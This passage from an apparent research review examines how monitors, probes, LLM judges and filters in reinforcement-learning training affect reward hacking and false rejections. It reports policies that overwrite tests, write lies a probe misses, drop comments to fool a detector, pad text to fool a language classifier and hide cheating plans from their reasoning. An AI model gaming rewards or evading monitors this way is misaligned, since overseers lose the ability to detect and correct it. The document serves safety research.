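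To compare these on one scale, the researchers measured the average penalty in the first 20 steps relative to the rest of the reward. The policy hacked less often in runs where this ratio was higher (correlation −0.65). But when the monitors were probes, these runs also had more drift in the policy's activations, though this correlation was much weaker (0.24).

Dropping flagged answers completely prevented drift in the probe runs. We can see a likely reason in the group of eight. When exploits score −1, the six unflagged answers have an average advantage of +0.29 and the flagged ones −0.875, so training tends to reinforce anything that lowers the probe's score. When the program drops flagged answers, both sets have an average advantage of exactly zero. Avoiding a flag then brings no general benefit, though an individual exploit still gains from it.

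Dropping rejected outputs did not stop the hacking. Policies still found hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With LLM judges as monitors, the researchers saw no benefit from dropping.

Under the strongest setting, a progressive penalty at double weight, the policy stopped solving problems in 40% of runs and instead wrote responses that the monitor was unlikely to flag. Some returned a function's input unchanged, and others printed "Hello, world!" or consisted mostly of blank space. Wong and colleagues count this as a way of hacking the monitor. It happened in only 12 of the 670 runs overall, and they attribute two of those to a different reward scheme.

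These runs show on a larger scale what happens to the five wrong answers in the group of eight. In a typical case, the monitor penalised most of the group, often wrongly. A few useless responses escaped the penalty, so they scored above the group's mean and training reinforced them. In one run, such responses took over after about 250 steps, when the penalties and the correct answers both disappeared and the only reward left was the half-point for valid code.

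A progressive penalty makes this more likely because it separates responses that would otherwise score the same. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and the monitor gives seven of them a score of 0.10 and one a score of 0.05. With a maximum penalty of 6 points, the seven lose 0.6 points each and the other loses 0.3. GRPO divides this small difference by a standard deviation that is also small, so the least suspicious answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, as much as the only correct answer in a group of eight would normally get. With a thresholded penalty and no answers flagged, all eight would get an advantage of zero.

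### Why dropping failed with perfect labels

Wong and colleagues also tested dropping responses based on their true labels instead of a monitor. This removed every successful hack from the policy gradient, yet hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

The definition of a hack explains this. A response counted as a hack if it overwrote the test function, passed its own version of the tests and failed the real ones. Training still included responses that overwrote the tests but failed even their own version, and responses that overwrote the tests but also contained a correct solution. The second kind earned full reward, so training reinforced the habit of overwriting the tests along with the correct solutions. When a policy with that habit reaches a problem it can't solve, it produces a hack, which the program drops but does nothing to discourage.

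Dropping rejected outputs can even make overwriting the tests look useful. Suppose the policy solves 35% of its problems whether or not it overwrites the tests, and that when it overwrites them, 80% of its wrong answers pass the new tests (the 80% is made up). Of 100 responses that overwrite the tests, 35 are correct, 52 are hacks and 13 fail. If the program drops the hacks, 35 of the remaining 48 responses are correct, or 73%, compared with 35% of responses that leave the tests alone. Overwriting the tests then seems to double the success rate, because the program has removed most of the failures.

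A penalty avoids this bias because the hacks stay in the comparison. With perfect labels, subtracting 3 points leaves each hack with 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer. Overwriting the tests then succeeds 35% of the time, no more often than leaving them alone.

The researchers addressed this by combining dropping with a monitor that flags more outputs, including many of the failed attempts. They recommend dropping over penalties for probes, mainly to prevent drift. Their other two tasks give this recommendation mixed support, since dropping helped with a probe against flattery in medical advice but made a probe against invented facts in biographies slightly less effective.

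### Penalties that worked

The penalties that worked best used accurate detectors. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a number puzzle in which the policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It can cheat by editing the test or by changing the puzzle's numbers or target.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After GRPO without a penalty, the fine-tuned model cheated on 96% of puzzles. They then ran the training again with a penalty p: a correct solution earned 1, a successful cheat 1 − p and a failure 0. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought cheating below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. The share of puzzles the model really solved recovered and continued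 to improve.

This worked even though a caught cheat still earned 1 − p, between 0.25 and 0.75, which is more than an honest failure earned. Detection was perfect, so honest attempts earned more on average once the policy's solve rate exceeded 1 − p. Without the cheating examples in the fine-tuning data, the policy eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles, just above the 75% that the smallest penalty required. In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, the solve rate was only 35%. A half-weight penalty could not have worked there even with perfect detection, because it requires a solve rate above 50%.

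The effect also carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained policies on two sets of ordinary programming problems and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. As the penalty increased, this share fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on the harder LeetCode problems.

Perfect detection was possible because cheating in this puzzle always means changing something the policy has no reason to change, and a simple comparison of the files reveals the change. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the monitor could recognise only some of the hacks. When the researchers penalised those, the policies ended up with a high rate of hacks that the monitor could not detect.

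*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports that strong penalties suppressed cheating in a coding task, but weaker ones did not. The policy, Qwen3-8B, earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus a penalty equal to a detector's score (0 to 1) times a weight. Without a penalty, 82–91% of its passing solutions were cheats. With the paper's own detector and a weight of 2 or 10, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes became more common.

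The researchers also tried a simple detector based on word frequencies, with a weight of 10. At first it scored a random cheating solution above a random honest pass 96% of the time. By step 240 this had dropped to 14%, far worse than guessing, because the policy had largely stopped writing comments in its cheating code. Cheats were back to 46% of passing solutions. The paper's own detector, which was not part of this run's reward, still flagged 96% of them.

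## What do false rejections of good outputs do to the trained model?

A filter that lowers the reward of everything it rejects also lowers the reward of good outputs it rejects by mistake. If these mistakes are unrelated to how an answer is written, they mainly slow training, but if they repeatedly affect the same style or kind of question, they can change what the policy writes and what it learns to solve.

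Nearly all the evidence comes from verifiers that check answers, not from separate input filters. It applies most directly to filters that, like these verifiers, score rejected outputs 0.

### Errors that depend only on correctness

Random errors multiply the learning signal by the factor J, which Gupta and Joshi give for a noisy verifier. The factor also applies to a filter and a judge together, if a is the share of wrong answers that the pair rewards and b the share of correct answers that get 0, whichever component is at fault:

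J = 1 − a − b.

Adding a filter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer and a share h of wrong ones. The filter then rejects a share c of the wrong answers the judge accepted and a share f of the correct ones, which changes J by c·h − f. If h is 5% and c is 90%, the filter raises J only if it rejects fewer than 4.5% of correct answers. With the same h, a filter that rejects one in ten correct answers, the rate at which the perplexity filters of Jain and colleagues flagged normal texts, would lower J even if it caught every wrong answer.

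But the judge's 5% is held fixed in J. If the policy can learn to write outputs the judge wrongly accepts, that share grows during training, so a filter that lowers J at the start may still be worth having.

Under a KL penalty, a low J also changes the optimal policy, and the effect can be large. If the starting policy answers a question correctly 1% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers it correctly 99.6% of the time when J is 1, 80% when J is 0.6, 17% when J is 0.3 and still 1% when J is 0. Progress also gets harder to detect as J shrinks, because the sampling noise doesn't shrink with it. When both error rates are close to 50%, telling correct answers from wrong ones takes roughly 1/J² times as many responses, or 100 times as many at J = 0.1.

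Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* that, in GRPO without a KL penalty, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The policy should therefore improve when J is positive, drift when it is zero and get worse when it is negative. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the verifier's verdicts at random. The table shows the share of validation problems solved after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

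| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Even with 70% of correct answers rejected, the policy made 40% of the progress it made with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes how fast the policy learns but not the result it eventually reaches. They acknowledge that their runs were too short to show this directly.

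At the same J, false rejections did slightly less harm than false acceptances. In a rough calculation for groups of eight at a solve rate of 13%, false rejections reduce the average push towards correct answers to 33% of its error-free size, while false acceptances reduce it to 27%. When few answers earn a reward, GRPO gives each rewarded answer a large advantage, which partly makes up for the missing rewards.

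The order may reverse late in training. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that the last wrong answers disappear faster when there are no false rejections. Once a policy is nearly always right, most of the low scores it receives are false rejections, which obscure the training signal from the few deserved ones.

### Errors that fall on one style

A filter's mistakes usually depend on what the text looks like. In a made-up example, a policy writes half of its answers in plain prose and half with heavy formatting, and all of them are correct. The filter rejects 2% of the prose answers and 40% of the formatted ones. Accepted answers earn a reward of 1, rejected answers earn 0, and β is 0.1.

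Suppose first that the policy cannot predict which formatted answers the filter will reject. The average reward is then 0.98 for prose and 0.60 for formatted answers. The difference of 0.38 multiplies the odds of formatting by exp(−0.38/0.1) = exp(−3.8), or about 0.02.

Now suppose that rejection depends on a visible feature, such as a particular kind of divider line. The policy can drop the divider and keep the rest of the formatting. Formatted answers without the divider earn a reward of 1, as does prose that passes, so the odds between them don't change. Formatting keeps 60% of its original weight and prose keeps 98%, so the odds of formatting fall only to 0.60/0.98, or about 61% of their starting value.

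| | Formatted answers | All answers the filter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 21% |
| Optimum, rejection unpredictable | 2% | 3% |
| Optimum, rejection depends on a visible feature | 38% | almost 0% |

The filter doesn't change during training, but in both cases it rejects far fewer answers by the end. A developer who tracked only the rejection rate would think false rejections had stopped being a problem, even if the policy had nearly abandoned a good way of writing.

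Most filters always give the same result for the same text, so in principle the policy can learn which texts pass. A rule about one character is easy to learn, but a threshold on another model's perplexity is much harder, and the policy may not learn to predict it in a short run.

Without a KL penalty, the effect could be larger. Rad and colleagues predict that GRPO eventually concentrates on a single correct way of answering, normally the one most common at the start. A filter that often rejects that way of answering could determine which one the model ends up using.

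In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made a verifier reject correct answers based on visible features. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an accurate verifier, both models went from about 20% to 90% correct. In one experiment, the verifier rejected any answer containing the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula, which the models normally used a lot. The models stopped writing the code and then learned arithmetic almost as well as with the accurate verifier, but later.

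In a more extreme experiment, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. At first, the verifier rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept writing English but padded its answers with repeated English words, which made the detector misclassify them. Both policies still learned the task, after a longer delay.

These planted rules are the closest thing in this literature to a surface-level input filter. The results are reassuring about accuracy, but less so about the policy's other behaviour. In the Qwen run, a developer who wanted answers in English would have stopped getting them. In the OLMo run, the policy learned to fool a detector because that was how its correct answers earned a reward. If a policy learns to fool a real filter to get honest answers accepted, it may later use the same trick to get exploits past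 the filter.

### One bracket and three languages

Real verifiers make similar errors, which affect some groups of outputs far more than others. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, gave three models the same 80 grade-school maths problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, and sampled eight answers to each. They compared an exact-match verifier with one that recognises different ways of writing the same number. The exact-match verifier never accepted a wrong answer. The table shows how many correct answers it rejected.

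| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

The 64.2% is almost entirely due to formatting rather than to Japanese itself. Of the 308 correct Japanese answers that the verifier rejected, 307 had angle brackets around the number. The other two models formatted answers differently, mostly in English, such as by putting the answer in bold. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B for a bare number, the difference between languages nearly vanished.

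This bias between languages appeared only when a model with its own formatting habits produced the answers. Zhou and colleagues also built a fixed test set by writing answers in many formats, with the same variations in every language. On that set, the exact-match verifier made errors on about 71% of the items in each of the three languages, so it appeared strict but unbiased.

Training on this reward may suppress correct reasoning in Japanese less than Zhou and colleagues expect. GRPO compares a Japanese answer in brackets with other Japanese answers to the same prompt, and the verifier accepted 36% of the correct ones. Training should therefore make the brackets rarer first, as it did with the LaTeX code. The exception is a question on which every correct answer has brackets, because then none of them earns a reward.

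The paper's own training test, with only 68 answers per model, is too small to settle what false rejections do to the trained model. After training with the exact-match reward, a model's accuracy on 17 prompts rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, while the gap between the languages with the most and the fewest verifier errors grew from 42 to 50 percentage points.

An input filter could easily make the same mistake, for instance by treating angle brackets as the special tokens that separate the parts of a chat.

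### Questions that stop teaching anything

If a verifier or filter rejects every correct answer in a group, all rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. This happens more often if errors cluster, and they do. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight maths answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a correlation of 0.53 between the verifier errors within a group. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight answers then carry as much information about the error rate as

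8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, and between about 0.5 and 0.7 for fractions, square roots and intervals.

Part of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions. If a verifier errs more on some questions than on others, pooling the questions produces a correlation even when the errors on each question are independent. Xin did not separate the two explanations or train any models.

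Clustered errors also do less harm than the figure of 1.7 suggests, provided they change each time training returns to a question. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and the filter wrongly rejects 40% of correct answers. If it rejects them independently, the push towards correct answers averages 65% of its error-free size. If it accepts or rejects all four together, the push averages 60%. The harm is serious when the filter rejects all correct answers to the same question every time, because more sampling then doesn't help.

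In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two language models to re-examine 226,000 answers that a common rule-based maths checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of these answers correct, and a manual check of 200 found only one mistake. This figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that were rejected. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

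They then trained two seven-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions. On average, the checker falsely rejected about 20% of all responses. Early in training, it found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, although the true figure was 35%. So on about one question in seven, the policy produced a correct answer but got no reward for it.

TinyV is a small model that rechecks the answers the checker rejects. Xu and colleagues compared training with and without it on questions selected because the checker had wrongly rejected answers to them. The last column averages their results on three standard maths benchmarks.

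| Policy | Verifier | Hard-to-verify questions | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules only | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules only | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules and TinyV | 69.1% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain is on the kind of question where the checker made its mistakes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average on the other benchmarks hardly moved, as one would expect if false rejections mainly deprive the policy of practice on particular questions. But the comparison may understate the wider benefit, because the researchers graded the other benchmarks with the same rule-based checker, which probably favours policies trained to satisfy it.

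The problem can also grow as policies improve. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports a finding similar to *TinyV*'s. It tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. The answers they accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest dataset. They rejected a smaller share of correct answers from weaker models. The paper's explanation is that only strong models solve the complex questions, whose answers can take many forms. The study compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training, so it is indirect evidence about what happens within a run.

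In that study, using the small model to re-examine rejected answers, before it had been fine-tuned, raised the trained policy's average score by 2.3 points over the rules alone. Longer training with the rules did not close the gap. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the gap was 3.6 points. Rad and colleagues' conclusion that errors change only the speed of learning therefore doesn't seem to hold for false rejections that repeatedly affect the same kinds of answer.

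### Evidence that a noisy verifier is good enough

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the strongest case for not worrying about false rejections. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems using GRPO with groups of 16 and no KL penalty. For each group, they reversed all the test results with a chosen probability, so that passed tests counted as failed and vice versa.

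At error rates of up to 20%, the policy's average score late in training was within 1 percentage point of its score with accurate tests. At 30%, it was 2 points lower. The best score in each run was on average 8 points lower at 40% and 30 points lower at 50%. The decline roughly follows J, which is 0.6 at an error rate of 20% and zero at 50%. These estimates are uncertain because the 95% interval at an error rate of 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and all the scores come from the same 90 validation problems.

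Reversing the results of a whole group is a mild error. It turns every advantage into its opposite, so on average the advantage is still the correct one multiplied by J. Plesner and colleagues found that, at a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups lowered the best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while reversing individual responses lowered it to 86.4%. The 86.4% figure comes from only two runs.

More importantly, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up. With 48 problems per step, each problem came up about 33 times in 260 steps. At an error rate of 20%, the policy received the right results for a typical problem about 27 times and reversed results about 6 times. A real filter that wrongly rejects a certain format would make the same mistake all 33 times. Plesner and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments do not cover persistent blind spots.

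Another experiment varied the two kinds of error separately. With 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, the best score was 89.6%, about the same as with 5% of each. But each false rejection marked every test result in a group as a failure, which usually left the group with no useful comparison. The experiment therefore shows mainly that skipping about half of the groups at random does little harm to training. It can't show which kind of error is worse, because swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages the same, apart from small effects of a formatting penalty.

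Finally, they replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. Both models recognised over 90% of the passing results, but the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter model and 70.4% with a four-billion-parameter one. The smaller model was wrong more often when it predicted a pass, which suggests that false acceptances lowered the score more than false rejections did. However, they did only one run with each model.

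So Plesner and colleagues' results don't contradict those of *TinyV*. A policy can tolerate many false rejections if they affect different answers each time, but it does worse when they keep affecting the same ones. The error rate alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### From verifiers to input filters

None of these studies put a separate filter in front of a judge. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained policies with separate monitors, but they did not measure how the monitors' false rejections affected the policy's style. Their advice to accept more false rejections to catch more hacks therefore does not account for any harm to the policy's style.

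False rejections by a filter could change a policy's writing more than those by an answer checker. A maths checker usually evaluates only the final answer, so its mistakes mostly affect how the policy writes that line. A filter that evaluates the whole response can also discourage long answers, tables, quotations or a particular language.

The score given to rejected outputs also matters. If it were −1 instead of 0, the formatted answers in the two-style example would fall to 0.05% of their starting odds if the policy could not predict rejection. If it could, they would stay at 61%, because the policy would already have learned to avoid the rejected texts. A negative score also ranks a rejected good answer below an honest failure, a case that neither *TinyV* nor the noise experiments tested.

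Dropping rejected outputs does less harm, because it has the same effect as giving them the average reward of the answers that passed. In the two-style example, every answer that passes earns 1, so all advantages would be zero and training would not discourage formatting. On harder questions, where some answers are wrong, correct answers that the filter drops would still not be reinforced, and the style it rejects more often would grow more slowly.

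## When does a filter in the loop produce the behaviour it was meant to produce?

Penalising misbehaviour can teach a policy to behave well, or only to avoid looking as if it misbehaves. Researchers have seen both outcomes with lie detectors, probes and LLM judges, sometimes within one study.

### Penalising the written plan

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on coding tasks while a second model read its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. A response lost reward if the reasoning contained a plan to cheat. A little of this training made the reasoning model more capable and less likely to cheat. With more training, the plans disappeared from the reasoning but much of the cheating continued. Because the penalty applied to describing the cheat, the model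 could avoid it by cheating without writing down the plan.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) showed that a monitor can lead a model to obfuscate its reasoning even if it reads only the final answer. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a habit of writing innocent-looking answers can spread to the reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning also makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces the two together. Most input filters read only the answer, so a filter may change the reasoning even when a developer leaves it unpenalised to keep it as an independent check.

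### Lie detectors that led to honesty or evasion

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied the conditions more systematically. They built 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything has gone wrong with the app's recommendations. The background facts include a log of the app recommending unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer admits this, and the lie denies it.

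The lie detector, a probe on the activations of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, helped to label the training data. A simulated cheap labeller preferred lies to the truth, but any answer the probe flagged went to an expensive labeller who recognised lies. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The researchers used these values to generate choices between pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the choices, and trained the policy against it with GRPO. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the fixed pairs without sampling from the policy.

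The table shows three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts. The original model lied in about 22% of its answers.

| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught | Share of the policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

If the policy could not predict which lies the probe would catch, lying would have earned less on average than telling the truth in all of these runs. With a recall of c (the share of lies the probe catches), an average lie earns 2 − 3c points, which is less than a truthful answer earns whenever c is above one third. At 57% recall, that is 0.29 points. The second policy lied anyway because it had learned to write lies that the probe missed, which earned 2 points each.

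GRPO policies became mostly honest only at about twice that break-even recall. Cundy and Gleave put the change at a recall between 60% and 75%, depending on the experiment. Above that range, an undetected lie still earns more reward than the truth, so the incentive to lie remains. The researchers think the policy doesn't discover this because the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn what they have in common.

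Results from a second reward model support this explanation. It was trained on the true value of each answer instead of the noisy choices, so it could recognise undetected lies more easily. Policies needed a probe with about 75% recall to become honest with this model, compared with about 60% with the ordinary reward model. But when recall fell from 88% to 70%, the policy's lying rose from about 25% to 90%, while the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose only from 35% to 55%. The researchers doubt that the rise in recognised lies can fully explain the rise in lying.

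A filter placed directly in the loop might need even higher recall, because its exact decision applies to every response the policy samples. There is no reward model in between to blur the difference between the lies it catches and those it misses.

The KL penalty mattered much more when the probe's recall was about 70% than when it was about 91%. At 70%, GRPO policies mostly told undetected lies when the KL weight was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as the weight increased. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run and Wong and colleagues' coding runs both used weights well below 0.05, although different reward scales make these numbers hard to compare.

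DPO policies lied in under 25% of answers at realistic recall levels, and the KL weight made no significant difference. A policy trained with DPO never gets feedback on its own lies, so it has little chance to learn which ones the detector misses. This makes DPO safer with an imperfect detector, but DPO also lacks the exploration that makes reinforcement learning useful. Cundy and Gleave recommend using DPO or a similar method, a detector with over 90% recall on relevant data, and a strong KL penalty towards a model that is already honest.

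### Rejecting flagged answers without review

In one variant, every flagged answer gets −1 without review, whether or not it is a lie, as with an ordinary rejecting filter. In preliminary runs by Cundy and Gleave, this worked about as well as review up to a recall of 90%. Above that, lying increased again, and one policy trained with a recall of 95% lied much more than the others. They suspect false rejections are the cause, because a truthful answer that scores −1 gives the reward model information about what the probe reacts to.

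In a larger follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) did not find this problem. When the probe's recall was at least 90%, rejecting without review left 10–20% of answers as undetected lies, about the same as with review. Rejecting without review did no worse even with a probe trained on different data that flagged up to half of the truthful answers. They didn't test how these false rejections affected the policy's other abilities, so we can learn little from the result about the harm to good answers.

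The main experiments covered Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. At a recall of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust only at recalls of 80% or more. The researchers also adjusted the KL penalty to keep every policy at a similar, fairly small distance from its starting point, so the result may not hold for training that moves the policy further.

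The larger models were more honest partly because they had started out that way. In a regression, the starting policy's rate of undetected lying predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. Similarly, Khalifa and colleagues found that only two of the eight models they trained on number puzzles without a penalty learned to cheat when they had not first been fine-tuned on data containing a few cheats. A filter may therefore get credit for good behaviour that the policy would have shown without it.

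High recall also came with few false flags only when the probe's training data matched the answers it had to judge. With matching data, for models above one billion parameters, a probe that caught 90% of lies flagged under 3% of truthful answers. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on other models' answers and applied it to answers written by an eight-billion-parameter policy, a high-recall threshold flagged more than half of the truthful ones. The second result is the one that matters in a loop, because the policy writes all the answers.

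*Did you lie?* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on scale alone. Across 31 open models, four kinds of lie detector worked better on more capable models. But all except the LLM judge became much less accurate on models that researchers had trained to deceive. The gain from scale was measured on models told to lie, so it may not carry over to a policy that learned to lie in training.

### Probes directly in the reward

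In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) put deception probes into reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the policy could cheat by hardcoding the expected test results. Some policies stayed honest, while others cheated and evaded the probe, either because their activations had changed or because they wrote text that justified the cheat. A strong enough KL penalty or a large enough probe penalty produced honest policies.

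Wong and colleagues agree with Taufeeque and colleagues that a penalty has to be large to suppress hacking, but the two groups report different effects on activations. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a penalty in the reward encouraged policies to evade the probe only by changing their text. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the same kind of penalty was enough to make activations drift, perhaps partly because their KL weight was very small.

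One of their runs shows that a penalty can suppress hacking while damaging the detector. They lowered the probe's threshold so far that it flagged about 60% of responses at the start of training. The policy never began to hack, so every flag was a false rejection. By step 400 the flags had almost disappeared, partly because the policy's activations had drifted. On a fixed set of real hacks, the probe caught 89% using the policy's activations from before training, but only 48% using those of the trained policy. Someone who checked only the outputs would have judged the run a complete success, even though the probe would have missed about half of any later hacks.

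A developer can keep this kind of drift out of the reward by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma-3-12B-IT. Probes identified claims the model had probably invented, and the policy had to retract or correct them. Other probes scored each attempt, and the researchers multiplied that score by marks for legibility and relevance. Because the probes ran on the frozen copy, the policy could raise its probe scores only by changing its text.

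The whole system included probes that kept running after training to flag claims and pick the best of 32 attempts at fixing each one. It produced 58% fewer invented facts than the original model, while the trained policy alone produced 10% fewer. The policy still made about 63 checkable claims per response, so it had not simply become vaguer.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to fix mistakes was easier for the policy than fooling the probes, though they say more training might change this. Honest work was also relatively attractive because no part of the reward favoured invented facts. A filter added to a flawed judge has a harder task, because the judge still rewards the exploit whenever the filter misses it.

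### Easier problems and more sensitive monitors

The first design change Wong and colleagues drew from their findings was to give the policy easier problems. In the coding task with the test-overwriting loophole, they compared three training sets of 992 problems each, of which the starting policy solved 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, the policy hacked in all ten runs on the hardest set and in six of ten on the easiest. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Training for 800 steps instead of 400 barely changed how much the policies on the easiest set hacked, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

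On a problem the policy can already solve, a hack earns no more than a correct answer. Easier problems also lower the accuracy a monitor needs to remove the incentive to hack, from 82.5% at a solve rate of 35% to about 75% at 49%. Even after learning to hack, policies trained on the easiest set solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems than those trained on the hardest. But at the start of training, the policy failed on about half of the easiest set, which left many problems where only a hack would earn reward.

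Wong and colleagues also recommend curriculum learning, which usually means training on easy problems before harder ones. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they changed which problems were in the training set, not their order. Deng and colleagues did vary the order, and found that putting easy problems first made hacking start sooner.

The second change was a better detector, which for LLM judges meant a more capable model. Asking the judge to reason first helped less reliably, and with reasoning GLM 5.1 seemed more easily misled by comments that justified overwriting the tests. Probes trained on the task's own hacks avoided drift only in repeats of the same runs. This makes them harder to use, because few developers could do every large run twice, once to collect exploits and again with a probe trained on them.

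Third, the researchers lowered the monitor's threshold, which catches more hacks but also rejects more honest answers. For probes, they also dropped flagged responses instead of penalising them.

### Results for medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues also applied these changes to two other tasks. In the first, the policy answers patients' questions, each followed by a leading question that suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer that agrees with a physician's reference earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. Without a monitor, the policy learns to agree with patients' wrong suggestions.

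A probe for flattery had no effect on the rate of flattering wrong answers at its original threshold. With all the changes, it reduced the rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 1.2 points lower than without the monitor. An improved LLM judge reduced the rate by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

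The probe was a poor classifier at both thresholds. On this task's test set, lowering the threshold raised the share of flattering answers it caught from 18% to 75%, but also raised false rejections from 10% to 48%. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 61%, so a developer choosing a threshold by accuracy would have kept the higher one, which didn't work.

The reward may explain why such a weak probe was enough. The policy's starting accuracy averaged 25% on the standard training questions, so a flattering wrong answer worth 0.5 would usually score above the group's average and be reinforced. On the easier questions, starting accuracy averaged 56%. Correct answers alone would bring the group's average to about 0.56, so a flattering answer would typically score below it even if the probe missed it. This calculation ignores how the leading questions affect accuracy, but it fits the researchers'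 finding that each change they made helped.

In the biography task, the policy writes a paragraph about a famous person. The reward depends on the number of checkable claims, the share of them that a Wikipedia article supports, and the quality of the writing. The loophole is that the number of claims has double weight. Each score in the table runs from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
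|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Trained with double weight on detail, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Same, original LLM judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Same, improved LLM judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Same, original probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Same, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge reduced the share of biographies that counted as hacks by 86 percentage points, to zero. The researchers counted a biography as a hack only if its detail score was above 0.70 and its correctness score was below 0.20. The policy's correctness was still well below the 0.49 it reached when the reward had no loophole, so the judge prevented the worst outcome but did not make up for the flawed reward.

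The improved probe reduced hacks by only 9 points. On its test data it had falsely flagged 32% of honest biographies, about the same as the share of hacks it caught in training. If it flagged honest biographies at the same rate in training, it was no more likely to flag a hack than an honest biography, and a larger penalty can't make up for that. Using easier subjects made the probe slightly less effective here.

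Wong and colleagues state that no method they tried fully removed reward hacking without reducing performance. The medical judge came closest, but the comparison showing no loss was with the unmonitored policy, which had itself learned to flatter. Wong and colleagues do not consider monitoring a substitute for fixing the environment. All their runs used the same four-billion-parameter model.

### What this means for simple filters

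Nearly all of these detectors use more information than an input filter does. A probe reads the model's activations, and an LLM judge reads the whole response along with a description of the task. An input filter such as a perplexity threshold or a list of banned phrases measures a feature that only sometimes accompanies an exploit. If the policy can change that feature and keep the exploit, the filter has the same weakness as the monitor of Baker and colleagues.

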